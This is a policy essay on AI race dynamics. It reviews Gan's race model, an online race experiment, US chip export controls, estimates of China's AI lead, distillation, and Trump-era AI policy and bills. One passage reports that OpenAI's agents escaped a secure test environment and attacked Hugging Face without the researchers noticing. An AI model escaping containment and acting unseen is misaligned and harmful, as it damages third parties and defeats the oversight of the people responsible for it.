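*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the forces that make companies hurry. In its model, three companies each choose a fixed share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Each spends another 5% on safety and uses the rest to serve customers. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the stakes of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

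The companies then race faster than they would under a common rule, because they are competing for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger it adds, since the other two bear the rest.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early brings no advantage in the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
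| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, that change closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the unlimited common rule. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, but it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

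Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research. Because Gan assumed these figures, the model is not evidence that companies race this hard. If they do, the model suggests that impatience and shared danger are too weak to explain it on their own.

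One company acting alone reduces the chance of catastrophe by less than a common rule would. If one company cuts its research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Extra safety work is also less effective than it looks, because the companies respond by racing harder. If each of them spent 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects it to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

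In the model, publishing every finding immediately would slow the companies as much as a common rule, because none of them could get ahead. It would also give foreign rivals the findings, but the model leaves those rivals out. Leaving them out also affects the result for a 12-month delay, which on Gan's assumptions cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. If a country delayed alone for 12 months while a foreign rival kept up its speed, it would need a lead of more than a year to stay ahead.

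Gan's results are more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's, partly because Gan's companies choose their effort only once and so cannot threaten to speed up if a rival does. That threat is one way Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep each other to a slower pace. Whether real developers could do the same depends on how quickly they would notice a rival speeding up.

### An experiment with paired players

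All these models assume rational competitors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race online in pairs, with each player acting as a company.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units of the game's currency, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

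The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as players with a maximum of 60%, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Players' general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum of 10%, which differed from the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, but they describe the direction of that difference inconsistently.

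The finding in the title comes from analyses the researchers devised after seeing these results. The clearest pattern in those analyses is that players imitated their opponents. Players had roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen it, depending on the version of the analysis. In the kind of analysis the researchers had registered beforehand, the figure is about 1.3, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

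The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis adjusts for the player's first move (*p* = 0.048), and not significant without that adjustment (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and being further ahead went with more Unsafe choices.

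One would expect imitation in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each side's best choice depends on the other's. The experiment is less informative about catastrophe, because the risk fell only on the player who took it. Two players who both chose Unsafe also earned twice as much in that round as two who both chose Safe, so apart from the setback risk they had little reason to agree to choose Safe.

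### What the models leave out

Most of these models describe firms. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but the firms in their model care only about profits. A government also cares about war and the lives of its citizens. That could make it more cautious than a firm, since it has more to lose from a disaster, or less cautious, since it may fear defeat more than a firm fears losing customers. A government also has to get its companies to adopt a safety level, since it cannot set one directly.

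In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety is a single quantity that a developer increases by giving up speed. Real precautions differ in how much they slow a developer down, and some, such as better security against theft, need not reduce its lead at all.

Many race models also assume a finish line and a large reward for crossing it first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, question both assumptions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that fast-followers sometimes do better than the pioneer, and that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They note that even in a perpetual race, a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead over the second company grows, so the claim that close races discourage safety does not depend on a finish line.

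How much safety a leader chooses depends on what it wants. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader turns all its slack into safety because it gains nothing extra from winning early or by a wide margin. Real leaders can use slack to sell more, attract investors or get further ahead. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms profit from being ahead, the leader sometimes keeps racing even though it could wait. A developer with enough slack for complete safety under Armstrong and colleagues' formula may therefore choose much less.

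## American chip export controls and the size of the lead over China

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can be more careful if it is further ahead. The United States has been trying to get further ahead of China since 2022, though not in order to be more careful. In September of that year, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the "sliding scale" approach to export policy, under which the country only had to stay a couple of generations ahead, no longer suited the times. For technologies on which many others depend, such as advanced chips, he said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

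Under the sliding scale, officials could let China buy better chips once the United States had moved on to a newer generation, but the new aim sets no point at which they could do so. Sullivan justified it by saying that computing speeds up progress in almost every other field, including military technology. He also said the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could gradually weaken an adversary as well as deny it technology.

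### How the controls work

Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department published the rules that put this aim into practice. A company needs a licence to sell to China any chips above a set level of performance, or the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also apply to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Officials can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or change the performance threshold.

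Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by designing chips for China that fell just below the threshold. When the department tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia designed another, the H20, which was poor at training large models but good at running them. The H20 became a bigger gap in the controls when developers began training models to reason, because that training consists largely of running a model on many problems. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* criticizes officials for taking months to act on warnings about the H20.

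The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the controls. It scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from Biden's last days in office, and it planned to block sales of the H20 but then allowed them. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* links the reversal to lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, with 25% of the money going to the US government. According to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), the conditions included a third-party review and limits tied to Nvidia's sales to American customers.

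By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to licensing records released by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) notes that approval does not prove that the chips were delivered. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

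Chinese companies have also got round the controls by smuggling chips and by renting them in other countries. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand. Renting was hard to stop because the rules covered the sale of chips, not their use from abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* explains that overseas data centres now need a licence for certain chip shipments if they supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. They may also need one to start serving such customers with chips they already have.

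In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing three more measures in the annual defence bill. Eastland describes them in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* as follows.

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.
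- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced chips after they leave the country.
- The Match Act would limit the chipmaking tools that foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML can sell to China. American officials would negotiate with allies first and impose the limits on their companies afterwards.

Congress has become much harder for Nvidia to persuade. In 2025 the company and the White House got a milder measure, which would have given American customers priority for scarce chips, removed from the defence bill. In January 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed an early version of the Overwatch Act, but the House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By November the White House was adding provisions to the bill itself, although The Korea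 Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that it had not endorsed any of the three.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many tests into a single index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

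A few of Epoch's scores show how rough such numbers are. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 when it came out in April 2025. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December, still below o3's score seven and a half months later. But a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had scored 145.3 in July. The margins of error on all three scores overlap, so Alibaba's model may have been as good as o3, in which case the gap that summer was three months.

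Epoch dates models by their public release, which leaves out the months of internal use beforehand. ChinaTalk's article on slowing down adds two months to the lead to correct for this, for a total of about nine. The two months are a personal estimate that outsiders can't easily check. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

Other estimates are close to Epoch's. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lead at six and a half months. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts Chinese models and open-weight models (ones that anybody can download and run) about eight months behind. That report was written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank whose estimate ChinaTalk uses.

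Some estimates are lower. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gave a range of three to six months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Innovations Like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models to be four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The institute looked only at cyber tasks, so its result does not show that China is catching up in general. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so this suggests a smaller gap, although Epoch was not comparing countries.

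Sacks, by contrast, has raised his estimate of the lead. In August 2025 he told Fox Business that the United States was "maybe three to six months ahead" (*China closes gap in AI model development*). By June 2026 his estimate was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

The smallest estimate comes from Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2026, which said the gap in model performance had "effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). The report put the best American model 2.7% ahead in scores on Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026).

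The 2.7% figure means very little, because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the percentage would fall to 1.6%, but the models would be as far apart as before. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons.

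That is still a small advantage, and it fits the judgement in *The Myth of the AI Race* that the two countries' models barely differ in everyday work. Ordinary users may not notice that one model is months ahead on hard programming or research problems. This probably explains why Stanford found the two countries trading the lead since early 2025, while Epoch found the United States leading throughout. Epoch's index is the better guide for a government worried about cyberattacks or automated AI research.

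### What the advantage in chips should produce

ChinaTalk also gives the numbers behind IFP's estimate, which starts from compute and subtracts what distillation recovers.

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months.
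3. Distillation gives the Chinese laboratories back about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead of about 6.5.

A compute ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, it adds about three and a quarter months. To extend the lead from 13 months to 26 through chips alone, the United States would therefore need eight doublings in total, or 256 times China's compute. Stopping distillation completely would add as many months as quadrupling the compute advantage.

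The estimate of 6.5 months is close to what Epoch measured, but this is weak confirmation because IFP had little evidence on the effect of distillation and relied partly on DeepSeek's published experiments. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese laboratories gain more than 6.5 months from following American ones, and that the true lead is nearer nine months. If it is right on both points, China would be more than 15 months behind without American laboratories to follow. The American advantage in compute would explain only part of that gap, and talent, money or data would have to explain the rest.

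The result also depends on which compute ratio is used, and the published ratios compare different things. 80,000 Hours describes 16 to 1 as the ratio between the two countries, but ChinaTalk describes it as the ratio between their top laboratories. The national ratio is probably much lower. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States has five times China's compute, and notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States about 74% of the world's compute, which would fit a ratio of five to one if China had about 15%.

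Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The comparison leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which are far richer than MiniMax or Zhipu.

The table applies IFP's rate of three and a quarter months per doubling, and its 6.5 months for distillation, to each ratio.

| Compute ratio | What it counts | Lead from compute alone | Lead after distillation |
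|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | Compute available to the top laboratories, including rented chips | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 to 1 | Spending on compute by Anthropic, compared with MiniMax and Zhipu together | 11 months | 4 months |
| 5 to 1 | All AI chips in each country | 7.5 months | 1 month |

For frontier models, the ratio between laboratories is the right one, since chips used to recommend videos don't help train those models. Using the national ratio in IFP's calculation would make China appear about to catch up. The national ratio would matter more if the Chinese government gathered the country's chips into one project, and it is also more relevant to how widely a country can use AI.

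### How much China gains by following

Distillation lets a follower skip much of the part of training that uses the most compute. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. The share was a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article. A follower can avoid many of the failed attempts by training on solutions a stronger model has already found. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

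Chinese companies collect such examples from American models on a large scale. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that in February 2026 Anthropic reported about 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose, through some 24,000 accounts. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on programming. In September Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages over five months, most from Alibaba. Anthropic has a reason to publish large numbers because it wants the government to act against distillation. A count of messages also doesn't show how much a model learned from them.

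Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. This agrees with IFP's figure, but Khan co-wrote IFP's August report, so the two estimates may not be independent.

Other researchers give Chinese laboratories more of the credit for the small gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese laboratories' papers. ChinaTalk accepts that these innovations are real but doubts that they explain the small gap, since American companies can read the same papers and, with more chips, run more experiments of their own.

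Chinese developers also save money by waiting, because suppliers often sell specialised training data and practice problems for much less a few months after American laboratories first buy them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that Chinese developers can distil from each other. If one of them gets past American defences against distillation, the rest can learn from its model, and none of them has to use scarce chips to generate the examples.

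American companies have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide most of their models' reasoning. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data Chinese companies harvest by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But Anthropic expects attackers to get around the measures, and Chinese resellers still offer access to its models. Hiding the reasoning also protects programming ability less well than mathematical ability, because customers have to see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. If the measures last, IFP's figures imply that the lead will grow towards 13 months even if the supply of chips doesn't change.

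### Whether the controls widened the lead

Supporters of the controls can cite the AI Futures Project's estimate that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. A company with a fixed budget would then get about 38% less compute, which is worth a little over two months at IFP's rate. Chan told a House committee that Chinese laboratories were short of compute, but blamed limited capital as well as the controls. Supporters can also cite the renting and smuggling, since companies would have little reason to do either if Chinese chips were as good.

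The clearest test so far is the November rule on overseas data centres. Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models because it lost access to rented chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article predicts that the American lead will grow from between three and six months to as much as nine. It is too early to credit the rule with any widening of the lead, because American companies were cutting off distillation at the same time, and one of the rankings on which China has slipped had just changed its method.

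The controls may also have helped American developers directly by leaving more chips for them. Transformer quotes Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who argues that demand for chips has exceeded supply since 2022, so every chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for customers elsewhere. Nvidia, which earns more if it can sell to both countries, denies that there is a shortage.

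Export controls do not stop a Chinese company from making a good model. As *Chinese AI Will Match America's* explains, they affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A country with too few chips can still give enough of them to one project, but it has fewer left for experiments, other developers and serving customers. This describes the past four years better than Anthropic's description of the controls as "incredibly successful".

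Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chips, and that the United States would then lose both the market and its influence. DeepSeek is now adopting Huawei's Ascend chips and rewriting software it had built for Nvidia's. The Trump administration used a version of this argument to justify H200 sales to China, saying that strict licences could protect security without leaving the Chinese market to Chinese suppliers.

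DeepSeek's move supports the critics' case, but a company can change suppliers without China becoming self-sufficient. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips are closing the gap with Western chips in their specifications, but that China still struggles to mass-produce them because it cannot freely buy the best equipment. It also finds that the software for them is unreliable and poorly documented. Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

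Refusing to sell chips gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to make their own, while refusing to sell chipmaking equipment makes that harder. Restricting chips but not equipment would therefore encourage Chinese chipmaking without hindering it. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so selling China more H200s would probably not have ended its push for self-sufficiency. On balance, the controls have probably lengthened the American lead by a few months. Their drawbacks will depend on how quickly China learns to make the equipment.

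### A lead without a target

Four years after Sullivan's speech, the government still has not said how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes putting the question to people in Washington, several of whom wanted tighter controls so that the country would have room to slow down. Nobody gave a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian suspects that a larger lead would not reassure them, because Americans have kept describing China as about to catch up even as repeated tests showed it months behind.

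Sullivan has since come closer to admitting the problem, writing in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described the later Biden policy as competing as hard as possible while using diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. A government could follow that policy with a lead of any size.

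The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* mentions building cyber defences as one use for the lead. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left the United States about four months to prepare its defences. But the export controls do not require anyone to use the time this way. They apply to companies that sell chips and equipment, and an American developer that gains three months on its Chinese rivals is free to use all three to build a more powerful model.

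## The Trump administration's policy of staying ahead

Joe Biden's government wanted as large a lead as possible over China, but Biden also ordered American AI companies to report on the safety of their models. Donald Trump kept the aim but revoked the order soon after taking office in January 2025. His administration has mostly treated domestic safety rules as too risky while China is close behind.

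### The 2025 order and the AI Action Plan

A few days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. Arbel and Tokson write that it directed federal officials to change existing policies that might hold back AI development. The order also required agencies to draw up a plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

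The result was the AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race". It calls for removing barriers to innovation, cutting "red tape", and taking references to misinformation, diversity and climate change out of federal safety frameworks. Neither document repealed an AI safety law, because Congress had never passed one specifically for AI. They mainly affected future rules, because they instructed agencies that might have written new rules to look for existing ones to remove.

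State governments could still write their own AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have withheld federal broadband money from states that ignored it. According to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Congress rejected the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an order on a national AI policy framework, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats these steps and the Action Plan as one strategy, and notes that states have kept passing AI laws anyway.

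The March recommendations, as listed in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), cover protecting children, keeping electricity prices down, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI, but not loss of control.

### The case for speed

According to the Action Plan, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Pete Hegseth makes the military argument more bluntly, saying that "speed wins". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has also warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

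This argument is strongest if recursive self-improvement works well, because a country that reached it a few months before its rivals could then extend its lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would grow this way. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, and think a rival would catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. A rival with far fewer chips might not catch up so easily. But people would also find it hardest to keep control of AI during rapid self-improvement, so the case for getting there first depends on the leader being able to manage what it builds.

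Vice President JD Vance is more worried about dependence. If the United States paused for safety, he said, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A milder version of this worry is plausible, since Beijing would gain some influence over countries that build their services on Chinese models. Arbel and Tokson reply that users switch between models fairly easily, based on price and convenience. If they are right, losing customers to China would be less permanent than Vance fears, and winning them would be worth less than the administration promises in its Action Plan.

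Opponents of regulation also argue that early rules do lasting damage. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that handles most AI bills, wants to beat China through innovation and does not want to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". David Sacks has warned that almost any guardrail would concentrate power in a few large companies and give China a chance to overtake the United States. He thinks existing liability law is enough to make companies careful, since people harmed by their products can sue.

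The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports safety regulation, gives a good example of a badly aimed early rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. A 2024 Colorado law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to check every year whether it discriminates unfairly, and to notify everyone those decisions could affect. Alexander thinks the law is based on an outdated idea of AI and will frighten small organisations out of using it at all. If China is betting on wide adoption, a rule like this puts the United States at a disadvantage in the area where China is strongest.

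Trump mostly argues that the danger isn't real. In September 2026 he called the industry's warnings "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," Trump said. Huang, who would sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down, has also dismissed the risks as overblown. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and that Trump pressed the board to take him back.

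The word "hoax" is hard to reconcile with what happened that July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without the researchers noticing. A leading developer lost control of its systems for a while, which is a smaller version of what the companies were warning about, though it does not show that AI will take over the world.

### Whether companies want rules to shut out rivals

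When Dario Amodei asked for a slowdown in September, Sacks accused him of "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would hold back newer ones. Sacks added that companies frightened by their own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and that they had a selfish reason to be careful, since a cyberattack that used their products could expose them to enormous lawsuits.

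People who favour regulation share some of this suspicion. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned about capture and "regulatory moats" in a September paper, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI has tried to shape the rules. It published a blueprint for federal regulation in the first week of June, and it backs the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision.

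The details of the bills count against the charge that they protect the leading developers. The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that spend heavily on AI research, and a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte praised it for sparing smaller ones the paperwork. The rules could still protect the leaders a little, because a small company would have to comply once it grew large enough to threaten them. But by then it would be spending so much on research that an audit would be a minor cost.

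Trump has made nearly the opposite accusation, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can't both bankrupt the leading companies and secure their position. In any case, a company's motives matter less than what a rule would do. Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, but it would lose ground to those that don't, which is why Amodei asked for rules covering all of them.

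### From voluntary review to the White House Accord

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was good at finding unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would share the model only with trusted partners. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among administration officials after the announcement. Until then, they had mostly dismissed warnings that AI threatened national security and had tried to override state safety laws.

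The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* uses unnamed sources to describe a dispute among the officials over what to do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted stronger protections. Sacks and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, feared that regulation would stifle innovation. Early drafts of an order would have forced companies to share their models with the government before release. Sacks called Trump to stop a draft he thought too restrictive, and Trump withdrew it, telling reporters in May that it "could have been a blocker".

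Under the order Trump signed on 2 June, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The government soon showed that it could stop a release anyway. Later in June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fearing that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The models were off the market for a couple of weeks, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in early July. Anthropic and OpenAI then treated the voluntary review as compulsory, according to the people who spoke to The Straits Times. Meanwhile, Bessent helped plan an independent regulator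 modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, but the plan was still being drafted in September.

That month Trump rejected the companies' call for a slowdown. He put the American lead at about a year, longer than most published estimates, and said he was concerned about what would happen "if we don't win AI". Later in September he wanted AI left "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this set him apart even from the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

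Before the month was over, Trump signed the White House Accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess their safety work. The accord is voluntary, though AP notes that it leaves later regulation possible, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

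These measures change the administration's methods more than its aim. To use its lead to make time for safety work, the government would have to accept losing some of that lead. Voluntary reviews and audits place very little burden on the companies, and none of the measures limits how fast they build the next model. Even the controls on Mythos only held back a finished model and did not pace development.

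The administration now accepts that some models are dangerous enough to hold back, which it did not accept in 2025. It can use export law to do this, although that law is a clumsy tool. It would have no comparable tool if it concluded that the danger came from the research itself, and so far it has shown no sign of wanting one.

### What safety rules cost the lead

The administration's main premise is that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. Alexander is one of the few people who have tried to estimate the size of this effect. In Astral Codex Ten, he considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and similar proposals, which require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy, test their models for catastrophic abilities, report the results and protect whistleblowers.

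1. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit groups that test AI models, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He allows $25 million for a big company to do similar work.
2. He expects training OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion, so testing would add at most about a thousandth.
3. People who work at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs in total.
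4. He adds another 1% for the next round of rules, which he expects to cover outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

An American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. Alexander admits that his estimate might be off by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules might follow. His figures can be converted into time using the Institute for Progress's rate of three and a quarter months of lead for each doubling of compute.

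| Change | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| Rules add 2% to training costs | About 3 days |
| Rules add 10% | About 2 weeks |
| Ten rules add 10% each, doubling the cost | 3¼ months |
| Chip sales cut the American compute advantage from 10 times to 2 times | 7½ months |

Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which would increase all these losses by a tenth at the low end and slightly more than double them at the high end. Either way, the rules he describes hardly affect the lead, but ten rules at his pessimistic figure would eliminate a large part of it.

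The last row comes from his complaint that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, also wanted to sell China advanced chips. He cites a projection that large sales would reduce the American advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about 2 times. The H200 sales that Trump approved had not had that effect by May 2026 because none of the chips had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. But an administration that puts the lead first should have worried more about selling the chips than about the paperwork required by safety rules.

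Some rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their models from theft, and a theft could wipe out months of lead at once. Alexander also suggests that small rules now could prevent an accident that would bring much harsher rules. The point about theft is more convincing, although reporting security measures does not guarantee that they work.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the administration's approach the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules seriously slow companies down, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall, and that all three assumptions are false.

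As evidence that leads don't last, he cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The figures come from Stanford's 2025 AI Index and are a poor guide to the lead. To show that rules need not slow companies, he cites a trial of a federal risk-management framework in which 67% of participants found that it streamlined their work. He also cites a study in which financial start-ups raised 15% more money after entering a "regulatory sandbox". But the federal framework is voluntary, and a sandbox lets companies test products under a regulator's supervision, often with looser rules. Both examples support light regulation and provide little evidence about the effects of a licence or a speed limit.

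Abiri is more persuasive about security. If abilities spread quickly, an American company that rushes out a model capable of helping design biological weapons soon makes the same help available to the country's enemies. Being first then offers little protection, and security depends on whether anyone checked the model before it spread.

A defender of the administration could reply that a short lead makes every month more valuable. A country two years ahead can make a mistake in its regulations and keep its lead, but a country six months ahead may not. Defenders can also point out that Alexander estimated the cost of only the mild rules of 2025, and that activists ask for more once they have won something. Alexander himself accepts that stronger rules could one day slow American AI substantially. His estimate also converts delay into money. That works when a company can make up the time by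 hiring more staff, but not when it must pause training for a month, because extra chips can't shorten the pause.

So the premise is false for rules that require companies to test, report on and protect their models, but true for rules that make them wait or limit their speed.

### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, a month after Democrats won the House and Senate, Congress was considering both kinds of rule. According to Hashim and colleagues, three competing bills on frontier AI would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. Two narrower bills would also let the government delay or stop a model.

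| Bill | Before a release | Power to slow or stop a company |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, but no binding federal safety standard | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval, for as long as that takes | Government can block a dangerous model |
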